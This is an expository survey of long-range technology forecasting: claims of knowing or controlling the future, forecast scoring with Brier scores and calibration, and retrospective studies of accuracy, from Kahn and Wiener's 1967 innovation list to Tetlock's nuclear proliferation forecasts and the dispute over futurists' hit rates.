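# Expert claims to know or control the long-term future of technology, and how forecasters can stay open to surprise

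## What long-range technology forecasts claim

Long-range technology forecasters predict which machines, materials and techniques people will have ten or more years from now, and often how these will affect the societies that use them. Armed forces rely on such forecasts when ordering weapons that take decades to build, as do companies and governments when choosing which research to fund. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of spread of a useful machine, material, technique or process.

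People who publish a long-range forecast usually also claim that it is as reliable as their stated confidence implies, which is a claim to know the future. People who claim to control the future make a stronger claim, that their own actions can bring about a chosen outcome decades away and not just influence events.

### *The Year 2000*

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist known for his work on nuclear strategy, and the sociologist Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. Both worked at the Hudson Institute, a policy-research centre near New York. *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book, names the US Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense among the institute's clients. *The Year 2000* lists one hundred technical innovations for the last third of the twentieth century. Kahn and Wiener also published a version of the list in *Toward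 the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal Daedalus, where they introduced it as a hundred areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur".

Some entries are now ordinary, such as pocket phones, home computers, and direct satellite broadcasts. Others are still science fiction, such as human hibernation for months or years, programmed dreams, and artificial moons to light large areas at night. The entries also differ in how easily they could have turned out wrong. Satellites might never have broadcast to home receivers, but it is hard to think of a thirty-three-year period without some "new techniques in adult education".

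Kahn and Wiener made conflicting statements about how confident they were in these forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, collected the relevant passages for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing a great likelihood of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. (A later panel of experts judged about 45% of the hundred accurate.) They followed the hundred with a list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main hundred more than 83%. Yet they also denied that the book tried to predict any particular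 aspect of the future.

Muehlhauser admits that it is hard to imagine anyone expected more than 90 of these entries to come true, and he considers a milder reading in which "a great likelihood" meant something like 65% to 90%. His inference from the shorter list seems better, since Kahn and Wiener chose to attach odds to that list. Still, a critic would first have to decide which of their statements to judge them by.

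### Four claims in one forecast

A long-range technology forecast can contain up to four separate claims. The first is that the technology is possible, meaning that no law of nature or insoluble engineering problem prevents it. The second is that it will arrive by a certain date, which depends on cost, demand, regulation and how many people are working on it. Forecasters often also predict how the technology will affect work, families or politics. Some add that a government, firm or commission can steer the technology's whole development towards an outcome it chooses. Evidence that a machine can work is little help in predicting when people will buy it, and even less in predicting how it will affect their lives.

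An early forecast about computing was right on some kinds of claim and wrong on others. Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the American Academy's Commission on the Year 2000, predicted in Daedalus a national computer utility with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices, through which people would consult libraries, order goods and handle bills. He was right that this was possible and right about the date, but his number was far too low, since tens of millions of American households were online by 2000. He was also wrong about the system's design, because he pictured giant central computers. He expected computers to change intellectual life and organisations more than anybody's daily routine, a view that was defensible for 2000 but hardly so ten years later. Bell also listed whether to create a computer utility as a single system among the decisions that would frame the twenty-first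 century. The United States never made that decision, and the services came over a network with many owners.

Journalists made bolder claims about technology's effects. Time's *The Futurists* predicted that by 2000 machines would produce so much that everyone in the United States would in effect be independently wealthy, and that even non-working families might have $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. The machines arrived, but they did not bring people such incomes without work. Kahn and Wiener warned of this kind of error, writing that scientists, engineers and managers who deal with modern technology often overestimate its social consequences, while people closer to the cultural heritage count too much on inertia.

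Claiming to steer technology demands more than other claims about the future, because it requires a correct theory of one's own influence as well as a correct forecast. At one of the Commission's sessions, the social scientist Fred Iklé discussed Atoms for Peace, the 1953 programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. He said that the government had adopted it because planners wanted something done about the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it had put Israel far ahead in the field. Kahn added that experts had foreseen the danger and that the programme's promoters never bothered to check. Harold Orlans, another participant, doubted the example because he thought nothing could have delayed proliferation by more than a year or two. If Orlans was right, weapons would have spread with or without the programme, so it deserves little of the blame and its promoters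 cannot claim to have controlled the outcome.

### Knowing a field and forecasting it

People usually count someone as an expert in a technology because of their standing among colleagues, years of practice or access to information, but none of these shows that the person can forecast well. An engineer who predicts that a beam will hold can test the beam that week and use the result to improve the next prediction, but may find out only once, after retiring, whether a thirty-year forecast about the industry was right.

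Knowledge of a field is most of what a forecaster needs to claim that something is possible, but it counts for less in claims about dates, effects and control, partly because the subject matter changes. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked a panel about world population up to 2050. The panel's members agreed much more closely on when simple birth control would be available than on how widely people would accept it, although acceptance was one of the main factors behind their population estimates. Training in chemistry or medicine helps in predicting availability but gives no special insight into what couples around the world will want.

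### Scoring a forecast

Words such as "likely" let a forecaster claim success whatever happens, so people who study forecasting prefer probabilities. One probability on its own still proves little, because events that deserve a 90% forecast fail to happen one time in ten. The remedy is to score many forecasts together. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, averaged over forecasts:

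$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 90% scores $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ if it happens and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who gives ten events 90% each, when only five happen, averages 0.41, which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time.

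Calibration and resolution both go into a good score. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give 70% happen, and likewise for other figures. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose that 40 of 100 possible events occur. Anna says 40% for every one of them. Ben says 70% for fifty of them, of which 35 happen, and 10% for the other fifty, of which 5 happen. Both have perfect calibration, but Anna has told nobody which events to prepare for. Her score is 0.24 and his is 0.15. The general relation is

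$$B = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the share of all events that happened. To get the calibration error, one groups the forecasts by stated probability and averages the squared gap between that probability and the frequency in each group, weighting by the group's size. Resolution is the same kind of average for the gap between each group's frequency and $\bar{o}$. Anna's resolution is zero and Ben's is 0.09.

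People are not naturally well calibrated. Muehlhauser cites a 1982 review of experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they said they were 90% sure of an answer, they were right only 70% to 80% of the time.

Anna's 40% would make sense as a starting point if she knew only the events' base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in comparable cases. But it can be hard to decide which cases are comparable. Gordon and Helmer asked another panel for the probability of a further major war, and the median answers were 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty-five. There were two world wars between 1900 and 1964, or one every 32 years. If such wars came at random at that rate, the chances would be about 27% and 55%. The panel's estimates were far lower, and it may have had good reason, since nuclear weapons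 had changed the consequences of a major war. But in that case the wars before 1945 are no longer comparable, which leaves almost no cases from which to calculate a base rate. No such war came, so the median forecasts score 0.01 and about 0.06. These are good scores, but they rest on what amounts to a single event, so they are almost no evidence of the panel's skill.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

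A forecast can be scored only if someone wrote down the event beforehand. The National Research Council, building on 1992 work by Faber and colleagues, distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, forecasters think they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't know the possible outcomes.

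Roulette is an example of risk. Gordon and Helmer's war panel faced uncertainty. Its members could name four ways a major war might begin, but had only their judgement to estimate how likely each was: inadvertence (11%), an escalating political crisis (45%), an escalating smaller war (37%) and a surprise attack (7%). A European speculating about the future in 1900 faced ignorance. Kahn and Wiener listed what the next third of a century brought, including the fall of five dynasties, the Great Depression and fascism, and thought that probably nobody speculating in 1900 would have predicted most of it.

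The outcome space is the list of possibilities among which a forecaster divides probability, and a forecaster is in ignorance when that list is incomplete. The Council calls this open ignorance when forecasters recognize it. People are in closed ignorance when they are unwilling or unable to consider that some outcomes are unknown to them. This condition is close to closed-mindedness, the failure to engage seriously with relevant alternatives to one's view. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged their ignorance, writing that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unanticipated breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what one could extrapolate from the present.

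### How forecasting became a profession

Organised technology forecasting began with the American military. In 1945 a committee under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the Army Air Forces, and the National Research Council regards this as arguably the start of the modern discipline. The committee used the simplest form of expert judgement, which is to gather people who know the field and ask them. In such groups, a forceful member can sway the others, and people tend to conform.

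RAND, the research organisation that the Air Force set up after the Second World War, developed the Delphi survey to gather experts' forecasts while keeping the experts apart. They answer questionnaires anonymously, receive a statistical summary of everybody's answers with some of the reasons, and may then revise their own. Gordon and Helmer set up six panels for their study, on subjects from scientific breakthroughs to weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 replied to at least one questionnaire, including 35 who worked at RAND.

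The science panel first named inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items. In the next round, each expert assigned probabilities to a series of time intervals for each item, which gave the year by which that expert thought the item had an even chance of being achieved. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975; a quarter of the experts said 1972 or earlier, and a quarter said 1988 or later. Gordon and Helmer accepted that as a consensus. When the answers varied more widely, they sent many of the items back to the panel, asked for reasons, and sometimes changed the wording.

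For drugs that alter personality, the median forecast went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The question and the panel's membership both changed during those few months, while the world hardly did. Gordon and Helmer said they could only conjecture why the range of answers had narrowed. Agreement at the end of a Delphi survey is therefore weak evidence that the experts have found the right date. Some researchers also think the push for consensus suppresses valuable dissent.

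Trend extrapolation, which needs no panel, extends a measured series on the assumption that whatever drove it will continue to do so. People use Moore's law this way when they project the performance of computers from its past rate of improvement. Many new products spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off, so forecasters fit an S-shaped curve to their adoption. The method goes wrong when the drivers change. According to Daedalus, Roger Revelle recalled at one of the Commission's sessions that a 1935 projection had put the population of the United States at 165 million in 1990. It was already 190 million in 1965. The man who organised the work had pointed out that the figure held only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but Revelle said everybody accepted the figure and ignored this condition.

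Kahn, who had worked at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, became known as a futurist for his scenarios, plausible stories of the future that expose planners' assumptions. He and Wiener extended current trends to get a "surprise-free" standard world and then worked out eight variations on it, though they added that thirty-three years without political and technological surprises would be very surprising. A scenario usually carries no probability, so nobody can give it a Brier score, and its users judge it by whether it prepared them. Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, credit scenario exercises at Royal Dutch Shell with getting the company to diversify its oil supplies before the embargo of 1973–74. People remember that success, but an unknown number of other exercises led nowhere.

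Forecasters came to have institutes of their own. Helmer co-founded the Institute for the Future in 1968, according to its *Our Future History*. Universities added courses, and Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. Rejeski and Olson say the American movement peaked in 1980. They blame its decline on failed and conflicting prophecies, the loss of leading figures, and a political turn against government planning, and they acknowledge some arrogance and overselling in the early days. One failed prophecy they mention is the "leisure society" that Bell and others had expected from industrial automation. Bell had not oversold the methods, though. He wrote in 1967 that no reliable ones existed, even for forecasting technology.

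### Hard transitions

Experts draw on experience, extrapolators draw on measured trends, and scenario writers usually start from the present. How much this reliance on the past matters depends on the kind of change ahead. One kind is a hard transition, an abrupt change in which previously measured relationships stop holding and people have little time to correct mistakes.

The rise in American births after the 1930s changed the relations that the 1935 projection relied on and made it wrong, but officials kept counting people and planners had years to revise. A hurricane creates time pressure, since a coastal city may get three days' warning, but the physics stays the same and the forecasters' models keep working. The summer of 1914 comes closer to combining changed relations with time pressure. Kahn and Wiener thought the First World War was probably the great divide of the period they surveyed,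 because it ended years of sustained growth and shattered Europe's political order. Governments had about five weeks between the assassination in Sarajevo and general war. Each problem makes the other worse. People can act in a short time if their model still works, but if it has failed, they need time to take new measurements and build another.

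## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Researchers have checked several large collections of old forecasts against what happened. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, most of the hit rates they found fall between about one in seven and four in five. Some of that spread comes from real differences between subjects and forecasting methods, and the rest comes from how each researcher chose and scored the forecasts.

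### The hundred innovations of 1967

Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations expected by 2000 is a convenient test because it has many entries and one deadline. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific backgrounds rate every entry. Muehlhauser describes their five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for plain wrong, and 5 if the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted an entry as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best ratings went to cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. The worst went to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

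Averaging can hide disagreement. If four judges rate an entry 1 and four rate it 3, the average is 2, so the entry passes even though half the panel thinks it has not happened. The judges did differ greatly over how many entries had come true, and disagreed most about vaguely worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Still, the total seems fairly robust. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same list alone and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

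Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. If they meant 90% for each entry, 45 successes in a hundred give them a Brier score of 0.45. If they meant 65%, the mildest reading of their remarks, the score is 0.29, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. They were overconfident on either reading, but this doesn't show that they knew little about technology. As Muehlhauser points out, there is no poll from 1967 of what other experts expected from the same hundred entries. Without one, it is hard to tell how difficult the list was, and so whether 45% was a good result.

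Albright sorted the list's entries into nine fields and found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct. In each of the other eight fields, which include transport, materials, defence and health, the figure was about 50% or less. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication equipment was getting steadily more capable and cheaper. He advises forecasters to look for sustained trends of this kind.

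The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, drew a less encouraging lesson about trends from the same forecasts. Someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and drugs, as he thinks the Hudson Institute did, would have expected far more progress than occurred. Only in electronics would they have expected too little. If Kay is right, most of the long trends that forecasters could extrapolate in 1967 slowed, so Albright's advice works only for someone who can tell in advance which trends will last. Kay also mentions automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible by 1998 but which he thought people did not want.

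### Methods and time horizons

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts from many sources on nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

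Each of these forecasts named a year, and Fye and colleagues counted it as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report that 38% to 39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, against 14% of forecasts of eleven years or more. They add that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% is little evidence of how accurate the longest forecasts were.

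Fye and colleagues also found that events forecast by experts were more likely to eventually happen than those forecast by any other method, although quantitative methods got the dates right more often. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This fits the idea that knowledge of a field helps most with claims about what is possible. But predicting whether something will happen is easier than predicting when, because a prediction without a deadline can hardly ever fail if it can still come true later.

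Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up restricted to forecasts of ten years or more. It chose seventeen documents from between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*, Gordon and Helmer's Delphi study, *Limits to Growth* and several United Nations projections. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from sixteen of them and found 761 specific enough to assess. Her team could determine the outcomes of only 435. They dropped twelve of these as outliers, all of them failures, which left 423 for the statistical analysis. Using the same 30% window as Fye and colleagues, she found that 152 of the 423 (36%) succeeded.

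| Method | Successes | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 41 | 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 128 | 31% |
| Expert judgement | 10 | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess (calculated) | – | – | 21% |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

Mullins concludes that all the methods beat an uninformed guess, but her test does not support this for expert judgement. The test assumes that a method is at least as good as guessing and looks for evidence against that assumption. Experts were right in 17% of 58 forecasts, which is not far enough below the 21% expected from guessing to count as such evidence. The experts may therefore have been as good as a guesser, but they may also have been worse.

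The random guesser in Mullins's comparison is also unrealistic. The guesser picks a horizon at random between 1 and 36 years for an event that is equally likely to occur at any time within 59 years. The average window of success is about eleven years wide, or roughly a fifth of the period. But real events aren't spread evenly over 59 years, and some never happen, so no actual person would have scored 21% this way. Open Philanthropy itself does not find the comparison convincing.

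Her other main finding is that trend analysis beats expert judgement, with 49% of forecasts right compared with 17%. That gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance in sampling, but it may have little to do with method. All but one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report, which asked panels about breakthroughs such as personality-altering drugs. Much of the trend analysis consists of United Nations projections of urban and rural population, which is easier to forecast because most of the people who will be adults in twenty years are already alive. Success also varied widely among documents that used the same method. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 68% of the forecasts made by quantitative trend analysis were right, compared with 20% in a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is about the same as the experts' rate.

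The scoring was also hard on the experts, because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, so an invention that arrived much too early counted as a failure. Nineteen of the events the experts forecast had a known date, and on average these happened about six years earlier than predicted. Some seemed to have happened before the forecast was made. For example, Gordon and Helmer's panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers took this as a sign that they had probably misunderstood what the panel meant.

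Unlike the earlier study by Fye and colleagues, Mullins did not find that forecasts became less accurate at longer horizons. Her success rates were 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 37% beyond twenty. This could be partly because the allowed error in timing grows with the horizon, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine years either way for a thirty-year one. But that can't fully explain her result, because Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep decline. They studied only technology forecasts, while Mullins also included forecasts about population, energy, natural resources and the economy. Success in her sample ranged from 41% for population to 19% for the economy, with technology at 37%, so the mix of subjects at each horizon could hide a decline or create one.

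Both studies also report that forecasters were as likely to expect events too early as too late. Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. If something predicted for 1990 still doesn't exist, the forecast was too early by at least a generation, but the comparison leaves it out. Long-range forecasters may therefore be more prone to expect things too soon than her averages suggest.

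### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, judged forecasts of twenty to thirty years much more favourably. They collected 81 statements about the ground warfare technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements in the fields they considered their own, making 637 assessments in all. Kott and Perconti rate the overall accuracy as quite high and conclude that such forecasts are good enough to guide investment in research. They also found that accuracy differed greatly between technologies for gathering and processing information and technologies with physical effects.

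They counted a statement as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. They did not require an army to have adopted the technology, reasoning that armies often put off buying a weapon until they need it, which depends on politics and not on the state of technology. This standard is sensible if one wants to know what engineers will be able to build, but it is much easier to meet than one that requires an innovation to have spread, as many of Kahn and Wiener's entries did.

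The judges could also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a statement that was half true. Most of them gave that score to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. When judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually adopted the prevailing opinion and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. Where a source said that a technology might be available if research went well, they rewrote it as a flat statement that the technology would be available by 2020. This made the statements stricter and easier to judge, but it removed the writers' only indication of how confident they were. No one asked non-specialists in the 1990s to judge which of the 81 statements would come true. Without that comparison, a high score could reflect either foresight or a set of safe predictions about weapons already in development.

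Kott and Perconti describe an older, simpler study. In 1981, researchers wrote eighteen scenarios about mental health care, expecting nine to occur within thirty years and nine not to. Thirteen of the eighteen predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is some evidence of skill, but the sample is very small.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

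The forecasters in these collections seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can properly work out their calibration or resolution. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began asking experts for probabilities in the 1980s. Most of his questions looked no more than five years ahead, and in 2015 he wrote that his experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by the five-year mark. But he also asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 some questions about the next 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored those forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last of the 25-year periods had ended.

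These questions are about geopolitics, though building a nuclear weapon is partly a technical problem. Forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change through war, negotiation or secession. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and left out implausible candidates such as Iceland. They classed anyone who had studied the subject professionally as a specialist.

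The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate row shows the score from using the actual frequency of such events as the forecast for every country. No forecaster could have known those frequencies beforehand, so this is a demanding comparison.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
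| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly did better than the other forecasters. Both groups were well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage was mostly in resolution, or how well their forecasts separated countries that went nuclear from those that didn't (0.046 against 0.023). In 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. The others gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons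 the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Judging from the pattern of forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues think this reasoning was common knowledge among specialists but not among other forecasters.

Specialists in border disputes and secession had no such advantage. They did slightly worse than everyone else, though the difference could easily be due to chance. On 25-year forecasts, both groups were only a little more accurate than the base rate. Expertise therefore helped in one field and not the other, although the two kinds of question had the same format and many of the same people answered both.

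Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997, including eleven proliferation specialists and nine border specialists. More importantly, the nuclear results depend on three countries, two of which held their nuclear tests within weeks of each other. The statistical analysis treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but a forecaster who was right about Pakistan over 10 years was almost bound to be right about it over 25. The specialists' advantage is therefore less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

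The result also depends on events that did not happen. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists got the better score. Had there been one by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 to the others' 0.73. The researchers did try changing some of the other outcomes, and the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger if, for example, Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon.

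The probability scale was another weakness. Forecasters had to choose from eleven values, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the researchers told them to round down to zero when a probability was closer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This matters because small risks add up over time. If an event has probability $f$ each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

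$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

At 1% a year, the risk over a century is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63.4%. It is a mistake to add the annual risks, which gives 100%, or to average them, which gives 1%. The same annual risk comes to 4.9% over five years, which forecasters would have had to record as zero, and 22% over 25 years. A forecaster who consistently assumed a 1% annual risk would therefore have appeared to see no risk over five years but a considerable one over 25.

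Tetlock and colleagues also checked how people had extended their five-year estimates. The compounding formula fitted the answers better than simple addition. But most people who began with a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The researchers suggest that these people stuck too closely to their first number. The formula also assumes that the annual risk stays constant, and someone who expected tensions to ease would have good reason to reject that assumption.

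### Wright's law and Moore's law

Cost forecasts are easier to score than most others, because anyone can compare the forecast price with the actual one. They also allow a fair comparison between experts and simple formulas. The two best-known formulas extrapolate a cost from its own history.

Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who described the pattern for aircraft in 1936. It relates the cost of a product to the total number of units that people have ever made:

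$$c = c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $c_0$ is the cost when cumulative production was $x_0$, and $b$ measures how fast costs fall with experience. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so if $b$ is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20%.

Moore's law originally described the number of components on a computer chip, but forecasters use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

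$$c = c_0e^{-\mu (t-t_0)}$$

where $\mu$ is the rate of decline and $t-t_0$ is the number of years since the starting date. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate $g$, the two formulas give the same forecast, with $\mu = bg$. Suppose that production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Both formulas then predict that the cost will halve in about six years. They part company if growth changes. If production starts to double only every four years, Wright's law predicts that halving the cost will take about twelve years, while Moore's law still predicts six. On the other hand, anyone who uses Wright's law must first forecast production, which can be as hard as forecasting the cost.

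Neither formula gives a probability by itself, so modellers add random yearly shocks whose size they estimate from past data. The shocks accumulate, so the range of likely costs widens the further ahead they forecast.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both formulas against experts. They collected cost ranges that experts had given for six energy technologies in earlier surveys, and generated the formulas' forecasts from data available at various past dates. They then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. Overall, the formulas' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their middle estimates were closer to it.

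But costs fell further than nearly all the forecasts predicted, whether they came from experts or formulas. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was that government policies and market forces changed the structure of the energy sector, so the earlier data reflected different conditions. The sample is small, with six technologies from one sector, and the errors are not independent because shared policies affected several of the technologies at once. The formulas also need a record of past costs, so they could not have helped Gordon and Helmer's panel forecast a drug that nobody had yet invented.

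### The dispute over futurists' hit rates

Two writers reached opposite conclusions in 2022 about how accurate futurists have been. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, paid the consultancy Arb Research to collect and score predictions by the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They had made many mistakes, but he thought they had been right often enough to undermine the common view that looking decades ahead is hopeless, and he titled his essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded a group of well-known futurists in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* and found that most had done badly. He also argued that the scoring behind Karnofsky's essay was too generous.

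Part of the disagreement arises because the two essays mostly cover different people's predictions, but scoring rules alone can produce differences just as large. Luu found that about 7% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions were right. According to Hines, Kurzweil's own count was 78% exactly right and only 3% wrong. Hines had put himself and his colleagues at about 67%, and was surprised that Albright's panel was so much harsher on Kahn and Wiener. Even in Hines's own grading of Kahn and Wiener's list, the share correct is 49% if near misses count as wrong and 74% if they count as right.

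Whether a long-range forecast counts as accurate can depend on how strictly it is graded. A 1972 forecast in Mullins's collection was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. A strict grader would call the forecast false, but one who allows a 30% error in the timing would accept any year from 1992 to 2008 and call it true. Either way, it would have been very useful to someone planning for climate change in 1972.

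Luu makes a strong case for grading vague predictions strictly. A grader who can choose among several readings of a prediction after the event will tend to find one that came true. Strict grading prevents this, and it also stops forecasters from getting credit for a machine that arrived by a different route and with different effects than predicted. The drawback of Luu's standard is that it treats a prediction that was five years off the same as one that was nonsense.

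A defender of Karnofsky can also reply that a low hit rate isn't always a bad record. Suppose someone makes a hundred predictions that informed people would each give a 2% chance, and seven come true. That is more than three times as many as expected, and an investor who had bet equally on all hundred at matching odds would have more than tripled their money. Getting ninety out of a hundred right is worse than expected if each prediction had a 95% chance. This reply can defend only futurists who presented their predictions as long shots. Many say their predictions will happen, and for them a 7% hit rate means severe overconfidence, however imaginative the predictions were.

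So "fine" and "poor" can both be fair descriptions of the same list. Karnofsky asked whether people can say anything useful about the world decades ahead, and a moderate share of correct, specific predictions is an encouraging sign that they can. Luu's strictness is more helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular futurist's next prediction, because that person needs to know how often such confident statements come true.

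### Obstacles to learning from old forecasts

Muehlhauser had hoped to settle such questions by studying past forecasting exercises. In a later review for Open Philanthropy, he reports that it is hard to learn much of value from them, for reasons that count against both optimists and pessimists.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer's panel expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources Mullins found counted people from age 15, and the two disagreed substantially. The 14% and 36% success rates cover only the forecasts that somebody managed to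 check, which may differ from the rest.

Even a clear forecast usually comes without a probability or a simple baseline for comparison, such as a trend line or a poll of educated people taken at the time. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how hard the questions were. A forecaster could get a perfect record by predicting only that the world's population will stay above five billion. One strength of Tetlock's study is that it had both probabilities and a group of non-specialists who answered the same questions.

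Muehlhauser also doubts that many past forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as he can tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises later checked the forecasts. Forecasters who don't expect to be scored may prefer to be interesting, or to please whoever paid for the report. Poor results from such exercises may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same people could have forecast with more at stake. Tetlock's participants knew that he planned to score them, but they worked anonymously and spent about a minute on each country, so they may not have forecast as well as people can either.

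These studies also cannot show why some forecasts did better than others. To find out whether trend analysis beats expert judgement, researchers would have to assign both methods at random to the same questions, then wait ten years or more. In the older collections, forecasters chose their own methods and worked on different subjects, which makes Mullins's comparison of methods hard to interpret. Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

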